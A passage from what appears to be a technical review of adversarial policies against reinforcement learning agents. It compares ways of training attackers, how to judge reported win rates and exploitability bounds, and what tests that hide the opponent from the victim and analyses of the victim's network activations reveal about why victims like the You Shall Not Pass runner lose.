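In Breakthrough, this attacker won nearly 100 per cent of its games. An attacker trained on the same kind of data, but with wins and losses as the reward, won about 40 per cent, and one trained on random rewards won about 10 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded games were wins, so a reward that didn't depend on winning may have been easier to learn from. In Havannah, the three attackers did about equally well.

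It is unclear how much the Breakthrough result shows. When Fujimoto and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's actual action probabilities and let it learn through play, the attacker made the games longer but almost never won. They have no clear explanation for the difference. The victims were also much less well prepared than OpenAI's humanoids. They had trained only against random opponents, because attempts at self-play didn't produce agents that won consistently.

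High entropy isn't necessarily a weakness either. In matching pennies, the equilibrium player is as unpredictable as possible and can't be exploited. The method would also be difficult to use on the humanoids. They almost never revisit a state, so the attacker can't estimate entropy by counting their actions in each one. Many policies for continuous control also add the same amount of randomness in every state, so their entropy is constant.

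In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train bystanders that share the victim's environment but take no direct part in its task. They reward the bystanders for damage to the victim and delays to its task, which are visible signs that it is failing. Because a bystander sees only part of the environment, they train a recurrent network to estimate the reward at each timestep from the bystander's past observations and the final outcomes of training games.

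The group tested this in StarCraft II battles and a highway driving simulator, with the victims' policies fixed. On one StarCraft map, the attack cut the victims' win rate by 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a conventional reward calculation, and training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. On another map, both methods cut it by 90 per cent. On the highway, the reductions were 90 and 25 per cent respectively. A tester could use the same kind of reward in a two-player game, although neither of these environments is one. In You Shall Not Pass, the tester might reward the blocker for each timestep in which the runner makes no progress. The blocker would then have something to learn from before its first win, although it might learn to slow the runner down without stopping it.

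### Choosing a method

Plain PPO with several seeds is still the sensible place to start. It needs no extra models, and no method in this section has a reported win rate in You Shall Not Pass above the 86 per cent that Gleave and colleagues achieved, although win rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. What to try next should depend on the learning curves from those first runs.

| The tester's situation | Method to try | What it costs |
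|---|---|---|
| Wins are rare, or every run settles on the same poor tactic | Policy coverage bonus (Zheng and colleagues) | A second value network, a large store of past states, and two settings, ξ and η |
| The adversary has to react to the victim, as in Sumo Humans | Imitator (Bui and colleagues) | Two more networks for the imitator and discriminator, and extra games for the imitator to play |
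| The tester has the victim's network but can afford few games | Activations as an input (Casper and colleagues) | No extra model, but a larger input and a choice of which layer to read |
| The victim's value estimate is available and wins are rare | Value estimate as a reward (Fujimoto and colleagues) | No extra model, but a risk of learning from the victim's own mistakes |
| The victim's reward is hidden, but its failures are visible | Reward for damage and delay (Peng and colleagues) | A reward model, and a definition of failure for each task |
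| Only the victim's actions are visible | Entropy of the victim's policy (Fujimoto and colleagues) | A large record of its actions, and a game in which states recur |

The exploration bonus is probably the easiest of these to tune. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in results for η from 1 to 50, or between ξ at 0.5 and at 1. Trying all four bonuses, each with and without the adjustable weight, takes eight training runs per seed, so a tester with a small budget should try policy coverage first and the others only if it fails.

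The imitator is harder to justify as a first choice, because it brought a large gain in only one of four games. It makes most sense when the adversary performs much worse without seeing the victim. A tester can check this with little compute by hiding the victim from a trained adversary.

A developer who has the victim's network should use its activations from the start, since the wrapper already calculates them when it runs the victim. The developer could also add an exploration bonus. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested this combination, but the two methods address different problems. The developer would still need to train a black-box adversary to find out whether an outsider could exploit the same weakness.

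## How to judge a reported win rate

The best-known result is that the adversary wins 86 per cent of its games in You Shall Not Pass. Other groups ran the same attack on the same runner and got much lower figures: Wu and colleagues report an average of just over 50 per cent, and Zheng and colleagues report 59.64 per cent for their baseline, the plain PPO attack. The normal blocker already wins 47 per cent of its games, so the runner seems seriously vulnerable if the adversary wins 86 per cent, but hardly vulnerable if it wins 50 per cent.

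### The best run and the average run

Gleave and colleagues reported the win rate of the best of five adversaries, while Wu and colleagues reported the average of eight. Wu and colleagues kept the settings and training length that Gleave and colleagues had used, so neither explains the gap in win rates. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the starting conditions, which vary from run to run and can make a large difference in reinforcement learning.

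This explanation works only if win rates vary widely between runs. If they followed a bell curve, the best of five would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so an average of 50 per cent and a best run of 86 would imply a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. It seems more plausible that the adversary finds the weakness in some runs and not in others. If half of all runs ended at 86 per cent and half at 15, the average would be about 50, and five runs would include at least one success 97 per cent of the time. Differences in the code or in how the groups measured the win rate may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues tracked the win rate during training, whereas Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 games with each finished adversary.

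The best run's win rate is the right figure for judging whether an attacker can beat this victim at all, because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, an attacker can train several adversaries and use the strongest. The average win rate is better for judging how reliably a single run finds a weakness, which matters to an attacker who can train only one adversary and to a researcher comparing two methods of attack. Since an attacker doesn't have to use an average adversary, the average that Wu and colleagues report doesn't support their conclusion that the plain attack poses only a minimal risk to the victim.

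It is best to report results for both a "few-shot" exploiter and the best exploiter found against each agent, as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) does for agents that play the board game Diplomacy. Against the few-shot exploiter, two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning held up better than one trained on recorded games, but the comparison was less clear against the best exploiters.

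### More games or more training runs

A win rate measured over n games has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{1000}}\approx0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 88 per cent, so luck in the games can't explain the gap between 86 and 50. It easily explains smaller discrepancies. Gleave and colleagues give the adversary's win rate as 86 per cent in one place and 87 in another, and the normal blocker's as 47 and 48. The decimals in 59.64 per cent mean very little, since even 10,000 games would leave a standard error of half a point.

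This standard error applies to one finished adversary. An average over k training runs also varies because the runs themselves differ. If σ is the standard deviation of their true win rates, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

Suppose the average win rate is 50 per cent and the standard deviation between training runs, σ, is 15 points. Eight runs, each tested over 1,000 games, give a standard error of 5.3 points. Playing ten times as many games leaves it at 5.3, while doubling the number of runs cuts it to 3.8. Spare computing time is therefore better used to train more adversaries than to play more games with each one.

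A tester also needs several victims to draw conclusions about a training method. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained five victims and attacked each with three adversaries. In Laser Tag, a two-player grid game in which players score points by tagging each other with a light beam, some victims resisted the attack and others didn't. Each group of three adversaries faced the same victim, so the fifteen adversaries are not independent tests of self-play. Likewise, training more adversaries against the single runner in You Shall Not Pass can't show how typical its weakness is.

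The formula also assumes that the games are independent, which may not be true if the players choose their actions without randomness. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool for testing trained policies. They tried it on Connect Four by varying the column of the first player's opening disc. The second player won every time when the disc went in four of the seven columns and lost every time when it went in the other three. If the seven openings were equally common, the second player's overall win rate would be 57 per cent, and a thousand games would repeat the same few results and add little information. The humanoid games vary more, but it is still worth checking whether an adversary wins from all starting positions or only some.

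### Checks on a reported result

The first thing to look for is the win rate of a normal opponent against the same victim. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary wins 86 per cent of its games, which is 39 percentage points more than the normal blocker, with a standard error of about 2 points on the difference. This comparison slightly favours the attack, because it uses the best of five adversaries but the only released blocker. The same 86 per cent would mean much less in Kick and Defend, where the normal goalie wins 80 per cent of its games against the median kicker.

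A reader also needs to know how many games ended in ties. The ant that jumped out of the ring tied 71 per cent of its games. Its success rate is 14 per cent if only wins count, about 50 per cent if a tie counts as half a win, and 85 per cent if a tie counts as a win. Zheng and colleagues define success rate as the share of games the adversary wins, but also equate it with one minus the share the victim wins. The two are equal in You Shall Not Pass, which has no ties under their rules, but would differ by 71 percentage points for the jumping ant.

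Ties can also make an agent look weaker than it is. *BluffJAX* (2026), which introduces a set of games with hidden information, attributes low win rates in some of these games to ties when time ran out. The safest approach is to publish wins, losses and ties separately, as Gleave and colleagues do in a supplement. Gimitest can log every game, which lets others recount the results under a different rule.

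When a paper claims that a new attack beats an old one, both should have had the same amount of tuning. Wu and colleagues ran plain PPO with the Berkeley settings, which had been tuned on two other games. They tried several versions of their own attack's new components in You Shall Not Pass, so some of its roughly 10-point advantage may come from the extra tuning.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods for training game players more strictly. It trains each method with five seeds, uses the same learning rate and other optimization settings for all of them, and changes only the batch size and training length between games, keeping the network fixed. This prevents researchers from tuning their own method for each game, although a shared learning rate may still suit one method better than another.

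Readers have good reason to be wary of weak baselines. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 7,000 training runs and found that algorithms designed for such games did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, the family PPO belongs to. They trained players rather than adversaries, but their result suggests that plain PPO can be a strong baseline.

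Win rates are even harder to judge when they come from different papers. Zheng and colleagues describe the attack by Wu and colleagues as only marginally better than plain PPO, because it won 60 per cent in Wu and colleagues' paper and plain PPO won 59 per cent in their own. When Wu and colleagues ran both attacks, the difference was about 10 percentage points.

The games used to select the best adversary shouldn't also supply its reported win rate. Suppose that five adversaries all have a true win rate of 86 per cent. After 1,000 games each, the highest of the five measured rates will average about 87.3 per cent. After 100 games each, it will average about 90 per cent. With 1,000 games, the bias is too small to account for much of the Berkeley result. A tester can remove it by choosing the best adversary and then playing a new set of games with it. Choosing the best moment in a training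 run creates the same bias, but an attacker can fairly do this as long as new games provide the score.

Finally, the report should include how long the adversary trained. Czempin and Gleave measure robustness by the number of timesteps an attacker needs. In Laser Tag, their victims trained for 25 million timesteps, and the adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million to start outscoring them. That is up to 60 per cent of the victim's training, compared with less than 3 per cent in the humanoid games. The adversaries trained for 50 million timesteps in all, but their average performance got worse after 20 million, so looking only at the final adversaries would have understated the attack. Some runs may never succeed, and leaving them out of the average time to success makes the victim look easier to beat, so a tester should also report how many runs failed.

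### What a successful attack proves

The exploitability of a victim depends on its worst possible opponent. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper about agents that adapt to their opponents, gives the standard definition, which in the notation used here is

$$\varepsilon(\pi_\nu)=\max_{\pi_\alpha}U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)-v^*$$

U is the adversary's expected score and v* is what it would score if both sides played an equilibrium. A trained adversary is only one of the policies over which the maximum runs, so its score can't exceed the maximum:

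$$U_\alpha(\hat\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)-v^*\ \le\ \varepsilon(\pi_\nu)$$

A successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which attacks the Go program KataGo, makes the same point. Later attacks can raise the bound but never lower it, so the 50 per cent average that Wu and colleagues obtained doesn't contradict the 86 per cent. It shows that the attack is unreliable, but the runner is still just as vulnerable to the adversary that Gleave and colleagues found.

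Calculating the bound requires knowing v*. In Sumo, which is symmetric, v* is 50 per cent if ties count as half a win. Victim 1 in Sumo Humans loses 88 per cent of its games to the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 38 percentage points. In You Shall Not Pass, nobody knows v*, because the rules may favour one side.

Gleave and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining exploitability as the victim's performance against its worst-case opponent, without subtracting v*. Under that definition, the bound is that some blocker wins at least 86 per cent of its games, or about 84 per cent allowing for sampling error.

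The result also proves that the runner and the normal blocker were not at an equilibrium, since another blocker does better against the same runner. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures a pair's exploitability as the average amount each player could gain by changing only its own policy. The blocker's possible gain is at least 39 points and the runner's can't be negative, so the pair's exploitability is at least 19.5 points. But the win rates alone can't show how much of this is due to a weak runner and how much to a weak normal blocker, so one has to look at how the runner loses before blaming it.

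### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack gives no upper bound, since a stronger adversary may exist that training didn't find. Repeating the attack helps, but slowly. If each run has a probability q of finding a weakness, all k runs will fail with probability

$$(1-q)^k$$

If five training runs in a row fail, the success rate per run could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a success rate of 10 per cent takes 29 straight failures, which is nearly ten days of computing at the Berkeley group's 8 hours per run on four processor cores. Even then, the conclusion covers only the training method, settings and amount of training used.

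Small changes to the test can also affect the result. Czempin and Gleave tried the attack on Simple Push, a game in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out. They found no adversarial policy. They then trained new victims in a version where the players could send each other tokens that had no effect on the game's physics, and the attack succeeded. An attack's failure in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence about another version. The result doesn't prove that the original victims had a hidden weakness, because the second attack was against different victims.

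A tester can make a failed attack more informative by first trying the method on a victim whose exploitability is known. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game, BluffJAX gives the exploitability of a random player as 0.4583, which is a perfect opponent's average gain over the two seats. An attack that earns much less than this against the random player isn't ready to use on a humanoid. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of check in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their learned opponent combined search with reinforcement learning, and its results converged to the true exploitability in small games. It also learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for board games, in a game too large to compute exploitability exactly.

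Harder tests of this kind became available recently, when Rudolph and colleagues released software that computes exact exploitability in five large games. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses it for one of its tests, a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The software takes the trained network's policy in every situation a player can tell apart, then works backwards through the whole game to find the best reply. This can't be done for humanoids, whose positions and joint forces vary continuously. A tester can still use these games to measure how much of a known weakness an attack typically misses, but an attack that does well in card games or on a small board may fail on a robot that has to keep its balance.

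## Hiding the opponent from the victim

In the videos of You Shall Not Pass, the adversary seems to win by disrupting the runner's network rather than by getting in its way. Safe RL Team relied on this kind of evidence when they concluded that their adversary, which won 71 per cent of its games there with seemingly random movements, was misleading the victim. But it's hard to be sure of a cause from watching videos, so Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the opponent from the victim.

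### The masking test

The tester keeps both trained policies exactly as they are and changes only part of the victim's input. If o_self is what the victim observes about itself and o_opp is what it observes about its opponent, the test replaces the second with a constant c:

$$a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid o_{\text{self}},o_{\text{opp}})\quad\longrightarrow\quad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid o_{\text{self}},c)$$

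In You Shall Not Pass, c replaces 24 of the 380 entries in the runner's observation. The masked runner still senses its own joints and any contact with its body, and the adversary still sees the runner. The two then play again, and the tester compares the results with the unmasked runner's.

If the victim is recurrent, the tester has to mask the opponent from the first timestep, because otherwise the victim's memory would retain information about the real opponent. In Sumo, the tester also has to decide how to handle a separate entry in the observation that gives the opponent's distance from the edge of the ring.

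Gleave and colleagues set c to a typical starting position of the opponent. They also played the masked victim against the normal opponent, to measure how much the victim ordinarily gains from seeing. These are the runner's win rates in You Shall Not Pass:

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, its losses to the normal blocker rise from 47 to 78 per cent, but against the adversary it goes from losing 86 per cent of its games to winning 99 per cent. The adversary's 1 per cent win rate in those games is about the same as that of a randomly moving blocker against a runner that can see it (less than 1 per cent), so the adversary is hardly any use as a physical obstacle.

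Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear trend in the other games. Gleave told Filan that in Kick and Defend, a blindfolded kicker can still do well by kicking in a random direction, because the adversarial goalie isn't trying to save the ball.

### Blinding the victim in five games

Guo and colleagues repeated the test with zeros as the constant, using adversaries trained with plain PPO and adversaries trained with their own reward-difference attack. The table shows the victim's non-loss rate, which is the share of games it wins or ties.

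| Game | Reward difference: before | After blinding | Plain PPO: before | After blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14% | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 98% | 48% | 97% |
| Sumo Humans | 53% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Sumo Ants | 86% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 24% | 64% | 98% |

The smaller changes may be noise. If each figure comes from 100 games, as in the paper's other tests, the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The supplement also contains a second set of non-loss rates for the same victims against the new attack, before any blinding or retraining. These rates are 26 per cent in Kick and Defend, 63 in Sumo Humans and 97 in Sumo Ants, each 10 to 12 points higher than in the table above, so a change of that size means little.

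The first two rows are far outside this range. In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, both attacks lose almost all their effect when the victim can't see the adversary. The new attack was stronger in both games, but blinded victims do about equally well against either attack, so its extra wins also depended on what the victim saw.

The other three games have many ties, which the non-loss rate does not distinguish from wins. Guo and colleagues report the victim's win rate separately in their supplement, so readers can work out the ties and losses.

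| Game and attack | Victim's wins, ties and losses before | After blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans, reward difference | 22, 31, 47 | 25, 42, 33 |
| Sumo Humans, plain PPO | 34, 31, 35 | 12, 56, 32 |
| Sumo Ants, reward difference | 15, 71, 14 | 13, 74, 13 |
| Sumo Ants, plain PPO | 57, 34, 9 | 37, 58, 5 |
| StarCraft II, reward difference | 1, 1, 98 | 4, 20, 76 |
| StarCraft II, plain PPO | 18, 46, 36 | 65, 33, 2 |

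In Sumo Humans, blinding the victim reduces its losses to the new attack from 47 to 33 per cent, which hints that the attack works partly through what the victim sees. With plain PPO, the victim's losses hardly change, but its wins fall from 34 to 12 per cent and ties replace them. Guo and colleagues describe this as a rise in the adversary's win rate and suspect that the rules of the game caused it, but their own figures show that the adversary won slightly less often. A simpler explanation for the drop in the victim's wins is that a blind wrestler often can't find its opponent to knock it down.

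The ants trained with plain PPO show the same shift from wins to ties. In Sumo Ants, blinding the victim does not change the results of the new attack. This fits the adversary's strategy of forcing ties by jumping out of the ring, which works regardless of what the victim sees.

The two attacks differ most clearly in StarCraft II. Blinding the victim raises its win rate against the plain PPO adversary from 18 to 65 per cent, so that adversary had been winning and tying largely because of how the victim reacted to it. The new adversary still beats the blind victim in 76 per cent of games. In the main paper, Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation that their attack exploits the victim better. The supplement suggests that the new adversary may simply be a stronger player, which seems the better reading. That reading isn't certain either, because any competent opponent might beat a blind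 StarCraft player most of the time, and they tested the blinded victims only against adversaries, not against a normal opponent.

### Starting positions and zeros

A mask replaces the opponent's entries in the victim's observation with other values, because the network requires a number in every entry. The victim's behavior therefore depends partly on the values the tester chose.

A typical starting position is a plausible input at any single moment but a strange one over a whole game, because the opponent never moves a limb. If the entries are measured relative to the victim, as OpenAI's description of the games suggests, the opponent also seems to back away from a victim running forward at exactly the victim's speed. In Kick and Defend and Sumo, players start in random positions, so the mask usually shows the opponent in the wrong place from the beginning.

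Zeros may be even stranger. Of the 24 entries for a humanoid opponent, 17 would cover its joints, and the other seven are presumably the position and orientation of its torso. MuJoCo stores a free body's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1, so four zeros don't describe any orientation. A height of zero puts the middle of the body at floor level. But many reinforcement learning systems rescale each entry so that its average is zero, and zeros inserted after that step would represent an average opponent, which is much less odd. In StarCraft, zeros might mean only that no enemy is in sight, which is normal for part of every game.

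An unnatural mask can itself make the victim do worse against every opponent, which would hide part of the improvement that the tester is looking for. A large improvement is therefore convincing with either mask, but a small one could mean that the attack doesn't work through the victim's view of its opponent or that the mask has introduced a new problem. This makes the Sumo Humans result hard to interpret. There is some evidence that zeros don't cripple a humanoid wrestler, since the one in OpenAI's wind test kept its balance fairly well with zeros in the same entries, but that wrestler had no opponent to fight.

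A mask can also help the victim by luck. A runner that sees a standing blocker keeping its distance has no reason to dodge and may run straight ahead, which happens to work well against an opponent lying on the floor. The 99 per cent win rate might then partly reflect a favourable choice of constant, and another constant might have given a lower figure.

In You Shall Not Pass, the choice of mask seems to matter little. The runner won 99 per cent of games when the mask was the opponent's starting position, and 97 and 98 per cent when it was zeros. But the two groups used different adversaries, and neither tried both masks on the same pair of players. A tester could do this with little computation, since masking needs no training. A recording of a normal opponent would also be worth trying as a mask, because its movements would look natural even if they didn't match the game.

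### What the test proves

The argument from masking to a cause has four steps.

1. The two sets of games use the same adversary, the same victim network and the same rules. They differ only in what the victim observes about its opponent.
2. If the adversary won by blocking or pushing, it could still do so against a masked victim, which would be worse at avoiding it.
3. The masked runner wins 99 per cent of its games instead of 14 per cent.
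4. The runner's losses therefore depend on what it sees of the adversary, and the adversary doesn't win by force alone.

The first step is true by design, and the third is measured. The second is weaker, because a victim that behaves differently also ends up in different places. Suppose an adversary's pose lures the victim into a collision that knocks it over. Masking would remove the lure, the victim would go elsewhere and win, and the tester might wrongly conclude that contact played no part. Gleave writes that the masking results show that the adversaries don't win by physically interfering with the victim. This is right for You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, but the conclusion also depends on the videos, in which the adversary never touches its victim. In Sumo Humans, victim 1 usually falls while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary, so the contact and what the victim sees may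 both be necessary for the adversary to win. Some later adversaries, trained against retrained victims, trip them, and in those cases the tester would also need to record contact forces.

Masking also can't distinguish an adversary that exploits the rules from one that is simply stronger. The jumping ant does equally well against a sighted and a blind victim, but so would a stronger adversary. The ant's use of a loophole is clear only from the separate count of ties and the rules of the game.

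The test also doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the victim. It hides the opponent's whole pose at once, so it can't show whether the trouble comes from an arm, a leg or the position of the whole body. Gleave guessed, in conversation with Filan, that a goalie's orientation might normally predict which way it is about to dive, so the kicker learns to step the other way. If the adversary puts its limbs in an extreme position, the same response could become so large that the kicker loses its balance. He added that he didn't think anyone understood this very well. Masking one limb at a time would be a simple way to start checking his guess, and the activations of the victim's network are another source of evidence.

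Testers could also run the reverse test, recording the adversary's pose during a game it wins and feeding the recording to a runner that faces a lifeless opponent. If the runner still fell, seeing the adversary would be enough to make it lose. The existing experiments show only that seeing the adversary is necessary.

### A cycle of winners

In the first table, neither blocker is better in general. The adversary is much better against the sighted runner, and the normal blocker is much better against the masked one. Nor is either runner better in general. Following the winners around the table gives a cycle:

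- The adversary beats the sighted runner in 86 per cent of games.
- The sighted runner beats the normal blocker in 53 per cent.
- The normal blocker beats the masked runner in 78 per cent.
- The masked runner beats the adversary in 99 per cent.

A game is transitive if its players can be ranked so that those higher up beat those lower down. These four can't be ranked that way because they form a cycle, like the three moves in rock-paper-scissors. This cycle needs four players because a runner only meets blockers.

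The result surprised Gleave, who told Filan that he would have expected a penalty shootout to be mostly transitive. An amateur has little chance against a professional, even though choosing to kick left or right is a guessing game. Gleave and colleagues concluded that researchers should be careful with training methods that assume transitivity, such as self-play. Without transitivity, an agent that learns to beat its latest copy may be cycling through strategies without improving overall.

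It is unclear how much this result reveals about football or wrestling, because the masked runner is an artificial player, made by handicapping a trained one. Gleave also described to Filan how to create a cycle in almost any game, by giving an optimal player a component that resigns when it recognizes one particular weak opponent. The weak opponent then beats a nearly optimal player, although the game hasn't changed. Non-transitivity thus depends on which policies one considers as well as on the rules, and Gleave knew of no good way to measure it. Developers can train agents from several random seeds and treat any cycle among them as a warning, but the absence of cycles guarantees little because those agents cover only a small part of what an opponent might do.

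### Why seeing more can hurt

It seems odd that an agent can do better with less information. Gleave and colleagues contrast their victims with an ideal Bayesian agent, one that holds probabilities for everything it is unsure of, updates them correctly on what it observes and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. For such an agent, free information never has a negative expected value, a result they credit to the statistician I. J. Good (1967). If U(a) is the payoff of action a and o is an observation, then

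$$\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big]$$

The left side is the best the agent can expect if it acts without looking, and the right side is the best it can expect if it looks first. After any observation, the agent could still take the action it would have chosen without looking, so its best action given that observation is at least as good. Averaging over all possible observations preserves the inequality.

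The expectations in this formula are the agent's own, so an agent with false beliefs can expect to gain from looking but actually lose. Suppose a blocker's raised arm shows which side it will defend in 90 per cent of training games. A runner that learns to go to the other side gets past 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a runner that picks a side without looking. An adversary that always raises the wrong arm stops the first runner every time, while the second still gets past half the time. A Bayesian agent that considered such a trick possible would notice after a few games and reverse its rule. The OpenAI runner can't do this, because its network is fixed and has no memory.

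The runner's failure doesn't contradict Good's result, then. It learned a response to its opponent's pose that worked against its training partners, and it goes on using that response where ignoring the pose would be far better. (In games with partly shared interests, information can hurt even an ideal player if others know that it has it. In a two-player zero-sum game it can't lower what a player is able to guarantee, because the player can always ignore it.)

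The value of sight to this runner depends on whom it meets. Seeing gains it 31 percentage points against the normal blocker and costs it 85 against the adversary. If a share x of its opponents are adversaries, the average effect on its win rate is

$$31(1-x)-85x$$

This is positive as long as x is below about 27 per cent. Gleave and colleagues conclude from the experiment that, in general, observing more of the environment improves an agent's performance in friendly conditions but gives an adversary more to manipulate.

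### Why masking is not a defence

Gleave rejects permanently hiding opponents from agents because most agents will rarely meet an adversary, and the defence would do them more harm than good. The attacker also wouldn't keep using the same adversary. The normal blocker already beats the masked runner in 78 per cent of games without any training against it, and a blocker trained to beat it could probably win more often by standing in the way.

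Hiding the opponent at random would do better on paper. A runner that secretly played blind in a third of its games would win about 43 per cent of the time against either blocker:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(53)+\tfrac{1}{3}(22)\approx 43\qquad\qquad\tfrac{2}{3}(14)+\tfrac{1}{3}(99)\approx 42$$

That is a large improvement on 14 per cent, though the mixed runner does 10 points worse against the normal blocker. The calculation covers only these two blockers. An attacker could train a new adversary against the mixed runner, and that adversary might learn a single behavior that both blocks a blind runner and confuses a sighted one. Hiding the opponent only when it acts strangely would hurt the victim less in normal games, but the victim would first need a reliable way to recognize strange behavior.

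## Unfamiliar inputs, network activations and the number of dimensions

Masking shows that the runner in You Shall Not Pass loses because of what it sees of the adversary, but doesn't explain why seeing the adversary does so much harm. The usual explanation is that the adversary pushes the victim off-distribution by taking up poses that normal opponents never do, and the victim's network responds badly because it never learned to handle them. Safe RL Team suspect that this is the easiest way to beat a well-trained agent quickly. But if unfamiliarity were enough, any sufficiently strange opponent should win.

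### Random and motionless opponents

Gleave and colleagues tried two strange, untrained opponents. One moved its joints at random, and the other applied no force and collapsed. Each won less than 1 per cent of its games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. In Safe RL Team's version of You Shall Not Pass, the runner beat the random blocker in 98.4 per cent of games and the motionless one in 98.8 per cent.

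The motionless blocker is the more useful comparison because, much like the adversary, it lies on the ground in front of the runner for the whole game. The runner evidently copes with a body on the ground, so the adversary must win through the particular way it lies and moves. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the victims are robust to off-distribution observations unless those observations are optimized against them.

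The results in Sumo Humans are weaker evidence for this. A limp humanoid falls immediately, and under the Berkeley rules a player that falls loses, so the victim wins before the unfamiliar observations have had much time to affect it. The limp and random opponents may also be more familiar to the victim than they seem. OpenAI's victims trained against old versions of their opponents, and the earliest versions presumably fell over often. Random forces also tend to cancel out, so a humanoid that moves randomly will rarely hold an extreme pose for long.

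In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless goalies won 30 to 50 per cent of their games. A goalie wins whenever the kicker fails to score, and kickers sometimes miss on their own, so most of these wins were probably missed shots. Safe RL Team's three kickers scored in 45 to 68 per cent of games against the random goalie and in 41 to 61 per cent against the motionless one. Each kicker scored more often against these two goalies than against any normal goalie, so the unfamiliar inputs don't seem to have hurt them.

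A random opponent is an even more important control in cooperative games. Peng and colleagues found that making one member of a trained team act at random could make the team fail much more often. They criticize an earlier attack on such teams for not showing whether the victims failed because the adversary misled them or because they had lost a partner.

### Recording the victim's activations

A network's activations are the numbers its hidden layers produce as it turns an observation into an action. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations at each timestep, 64 from each of two layers, while the first victim in each game played 20,000 timesteps against each of several opponents. They wanted to know how typical these activations were of play against a normal opponent.

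To measure this, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a cloud of points as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. With 20 clusters, the probability density of an activation vector h is

$$p(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}w_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each cluster has a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ that sets its size and shape, and a weight w. The score is the log-likelihood, ln p(h), and a low score means the activations are unlike those in the games used to fit the model, which were all against one normal opponent. The group held back some data from that opponent for validation. They compared models with 5 to 80 clusters and chose 20 because it did best in most cases and second best in the rest.

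The adversary produced the lowest scores, but the random opponent's were only slightly higher. Other normal opponents, trained from different random seeds, scored almost as high as the validation data, except in Sumo Humans, where they scored as low as the random opponent. Safe RL Team repeated the analysis and also found that the adversary's activations were very unlikely under the model in most cases.

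Log-likelihoods can make modest differences look enormous when there are 128 dimensions. Suppose that a single cluster describes normal play and that, against a new opponent, every activation varies 41 per cent more widely around the same average. This doubles the variance, so the average log-likelihood falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times128\times(2-1)=64$$

and the likelihood itself falls by a factor of more than 10²⁷. The model also has to estimate about 8,400 numbers for each cluster from an average of 1,000 timesteps, many of them nearly identical because they come from consecutive moments in a game. The order of the opponents is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

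Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. For one of the kickers, the points for the adversary, the random goalie and the normal goalie form clearly separate groups, and the adversary's are the most spread out. The researchers tried eight values of the method's main setting, from 5 to 1,000, and chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it means the plot can't be used to test whether the groups are separate. The spread of a group is also hard to interpret because t-SNE tends to distort it.

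### Whether unusual activations cause the losses

The activation scores don't explain who wins. In You Shall Not Pass, the random blocker and the adversary both produce very unusual activations in the victim, but the random blocker almost never wins, while the adversary wins 86 per cent of the time. In Sumo Humans, normal wrestlers are capable opponents, yet they produce activations as unusual as those from random play. An unusual activation pattern may mean only that the victim hasn't met this opponent before.

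This can't be checked in You Shall Not Pass, because OpenAI released only one normal blocker. A second one might look just as unusual to the runner as the adversary does. The mixture model also measures how much activations differ from those in play against one finished opponent, not from everything the victim met in training. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the victim had never been in a similar situation.

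The unusual activations could even be a result of losing. Only 24 of the runner's 380 observation entries describe its opponent, and most of the rest describe its own body. A runner that is stumbling or lying on the floor will have unusual activations, whatever the cause. If the score is averaged over whole games, it mixes moments before the runner starts to stumble with moments after.

A tester could separate them by scoring only the timesteps before the runner starts to lose its balance. It would also help to compare the 14 per cent of games that the runner wins against the adversary with the games it loses. If unusual activations cause its falls, its activations should be less unusual early in the games it wins. Neither comparison needs new training.

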